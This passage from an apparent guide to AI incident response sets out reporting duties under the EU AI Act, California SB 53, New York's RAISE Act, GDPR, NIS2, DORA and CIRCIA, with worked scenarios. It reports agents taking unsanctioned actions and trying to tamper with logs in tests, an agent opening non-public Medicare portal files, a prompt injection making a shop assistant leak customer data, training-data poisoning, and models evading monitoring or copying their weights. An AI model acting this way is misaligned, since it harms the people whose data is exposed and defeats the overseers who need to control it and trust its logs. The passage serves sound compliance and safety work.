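Real incidents show that quick containment is possible. AISI isolated its machines within an hour of noticing the traffic from its agents in July 2026. Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, within 24 hours of its release in 2016. According to OWASP, users had taught it to write racist messages within hours. Neither case shows whether a written plan made the response faster.

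They do show that noticing can take longer than stopping. AISI's agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for up to three days before anyone saw the traffic. If harm accumulates at a steady rate $h$, the total is

$$H=h\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{contain}}).$$

If rehearsals cut containment from ten hours to one, the total harm falls by about 1% when detection takes 30 days and by 82% when it takes an hour. The bank would therefore gain more from better tests of its weekly versions than from faster responders. An organisation that monitors an agent live has more reason to practise switching it off.

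## Who must be told about an AI incident, and how soon?

A legal deadline for reporting an incident may already be running while responders are still containing it. Few laws specifically cover AI incidents, and those that do apply to high-risk systems in the EU and the developers of the largest models. Most organisations are more likely to have to report under older rules on personal data, network security or banking, which apply whether or not a model was involved.

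The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must report. NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services, DORA is an EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, and CIRCIA is a US statute on critical infrastructure.

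| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights law | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
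| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Provider learns that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
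| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| GDPR | Controller | Breach of security affecting personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Awareness | 72 hours | Data protection authority; also the people affected, if the risk is high |
| NIS2 | Essential and important entities | Significant incident | Awareness | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | National response team or authority |
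| DORA | Financial firms | Major technology incident | Classification as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 from awareness | Financial supervisor |
| US bank rule | Banks | Computer-security incident that seriously disrupts the bank, or probably will | The bank determines that it has one | 36 hours | Main federal regulator |
| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |

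The CIRCIA deadline applies to operators only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA had moved its target for that rule to May 2026, so operators should check the rule's status before relying on the last row.

Several deadlines can apply at once. Suppose staff at an EU bank learn at 9 a.m. on Monday that a chatbot has leaked customers' data, and at 11 a.m. they classify the incident as major. The first DORA notice is due by 3 p.m. that day and the GDPR notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The playbook should tell staff to write down when they learned each fact, because the deadlines depend on those times.

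### Does the EU's duty for high-risk systems apply yet?

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. Its list includes software that screens job applicants, such as the CV screener, and software that scores people's credit. It expressly excludes software that detects financial fraud, such as the bank's classifier.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system caused a serious incident. The 15 days are an outer limit, so the provider can't spend them looking for proof. It may send an incomplete report first. Before it informs the authorities, it must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the suspect model to see whether the fault disappears could break this rule, so engineers should experiment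 on a copy.

It is less clear whether this duty has begun. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay applies only to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in another chapter and kept the general start date of 2 August 2026, as shown in the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), accordingly lists incident reporting as in force.

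But Section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, and until that test applies, it is unclear who must report. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the Act does not require the maker of a CV screener on sale today to report anything before December 2027.

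The best argument against that reading is that the legislators changed many dates in July but left this one alone. The literal reading still seems stronger, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems needs a definition of high-risk. But a provider that relies on the literal reading after a serious incident would take a legal risk to avoid a fairly short report.

The deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident is in Section 3, so the postponement clearly covers it. Until the duty applies, a company that sells a CV screener should include it in its contracts. Otherwise, the company may not hear about incidents at all.

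The July regulation also changed where some reports go. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it usually reports to the AI Office, which informs the national authority.

The Act required official guidance by 2 August 2025, but a draft appeared only on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

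### Developers of the largest models

The AI Act has a separate duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the provision on fines since 2 August 2026. The Act requires a report "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers may choose to sign, turns this into numbers:

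- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for other serious harm, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it. A developer that hears of an attack but doesn't connect it with its own agents has no deadline yet, so developers benefit from weak monitoring. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the response. The root cause can follow. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the reporting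 template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It defines an incident much more narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to dangers on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

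A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law's civil penalty doesn't apply to them.

New York's law requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California's allows 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* adds that a reasonable belief that an incident occurred is enough to trigger the duty. The law may not produce many more reports, though. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states define catastrophic risk identically. The report form in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also matches California's: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short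 description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

### Four incidents under these rules

**Harmful drift.** A CV screener may gradually start rejecting more older applicants without any attacker being involved. If this breaks discrimination law, it is a serious incident under the AI Act, and once Article 73 applies to it, the provider must report it within 15 days of "becoming aware". It can be hard to decide when that happens, because a drift alarm shows that the applicants have changed but isn't evidence of discrimination. A cautious provider would start counting when a qualified person first thinks discrimination is reasonably likely. The GDPR's breach rule doesn't apply because no security failed. NIS2 and DORA also concern events that compromise data or services, so a slow loss of accuracy probably falls outside them. If the bank's fraud classifier drifts and misses more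 fraud, no rule in the table clearly requires a report.

Suppose a prompt injection hidden in a product review makes the furniture shop's assistant send a customer's address and order history to a stranger. The security the GDPR demands includes preventing unauthorised disclosure, so the shop would have a weak argument if it claimed that no security measure failed, since the assistant used only the permissions it had. The shop should assume it has 72 hours, weekends included, to notify the data protection authority, starting when it is reasonably certain that personal data got out. If a supplier that handles the data for the shop discovers the leak, it must tell the shop without undue delay. Customer service isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 73 adds no reporting duty here.

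Suppose the bank had found the gift-card poisoning while version 3 was still in testing, and never put the model into production. Nobody would have been harmed, so the AI laws would not require a report. If the criminals had broken into the bank's systems to change the training data, the bank might have to report the intrusion under DORA. If they had only lied when the bank asked about their purchases, there would have been no intrusion, so the bank would probably not have to tell anyone, and other banks might then face the same criminals without warning.

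**A test that reaches an outside system.** Reporting duties depend on who runs the test. OpenAI, which signed the EU code in 2025, connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face on 19–20 July 2026. If the code covered that incident, which is unclear, the first report was due by about 25 July. The code extends to the "entire model lifecycle", but OpenAI never intended to release one of the two models under test, and the text doesn't specify whether the harm must occur in the EU. Under California law, only the deception category could apply, because nobody had died or been injured. Agents tried to tamper with logs during a test of hacking skill, but a regulator would have to show that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. AISI and Irregular were testing other companies' models, so the AI Act's duties on providers probably didn't apply to them.

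### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

Unless the portal's operators had noticed the access themselves, they couldn't use that time to close the route the agent had used, check whether anyone else had found it, or decide whether to warn people. Evidence may also expire in the meantime. A portal that keeps its access logs for 90 days would delete the record of a 10 June visit on 8 September, two days before a notice sent on 10 September. A notice in August would have come in time to save the record.

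Data protection law does little to close this gap. Under Australia's breach scheme, as under the GDPR, the duty to notify falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a breach it doesn't know about. A five-day limit like the one in the EU code would have expired by 5 September at the latest. A 15-day limit might not have expired if OpenAI learned of the access late in August.

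Any organisation that runs agents should plan to warn anyone outside it who is affected on the same day, without waiting to understand the cause. The first message needs to include only the time, the system involved, the account or address the agent used, and what the agent opened.

### Should organisations share more than the law requires?

One reason to share incident reports more widely is that an organisation looking only at its own records will probably never recognise a pattern in rare faults. If a particular fault causes harm at any one organisation once in 20 years, 40 organisations that pool their reports would see about two cases a year. Reporting near misses adds more cases without waiting for harm. A reporting rule that covered only harm would have excluded all the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, since none is known to have done damage.

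The EU code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, and asks for patterns in near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident. NIS2 goes further by letting organisations report near misses voluntarily without taking on new obligations. Shared reports are useful only if they are comparable, and the European Commission (2025) wants AI Act reporting to follow the OECD's common framework wherever possible.

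Companies object that reports contain trade secrets and security details. California accepts this objection and exempts incident reports from public records requests, because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response. It will instead publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. Anonymity should work better for banks and shops than for frontier developers, which are so few that readers could guess which company a report describes.

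Publishing a working attack can help the next attacker, which is a good reason to share the details in stages, but not to keep them secret. They can go first to the owner of the affected system, then to regulators and similar organisations, and to the public after the repair. Hugging Face published its account three days after the attack ended, once it had fixed the vulnerabilities.

Liability is the hardest objection to answer. According to act legal, the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop a customer from using the facts in court. US aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files within ten days. A similar rule for AI could protect the report but leave the underlying logs available to courts, so that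 a negligent company couldn't hide evidence by reporting it. Without some protection, a company that reports a near miss takes on all the legal risk while its competitors get most of the benefit, so purely voluntary schemes will probably miss the most embarrassing cases.
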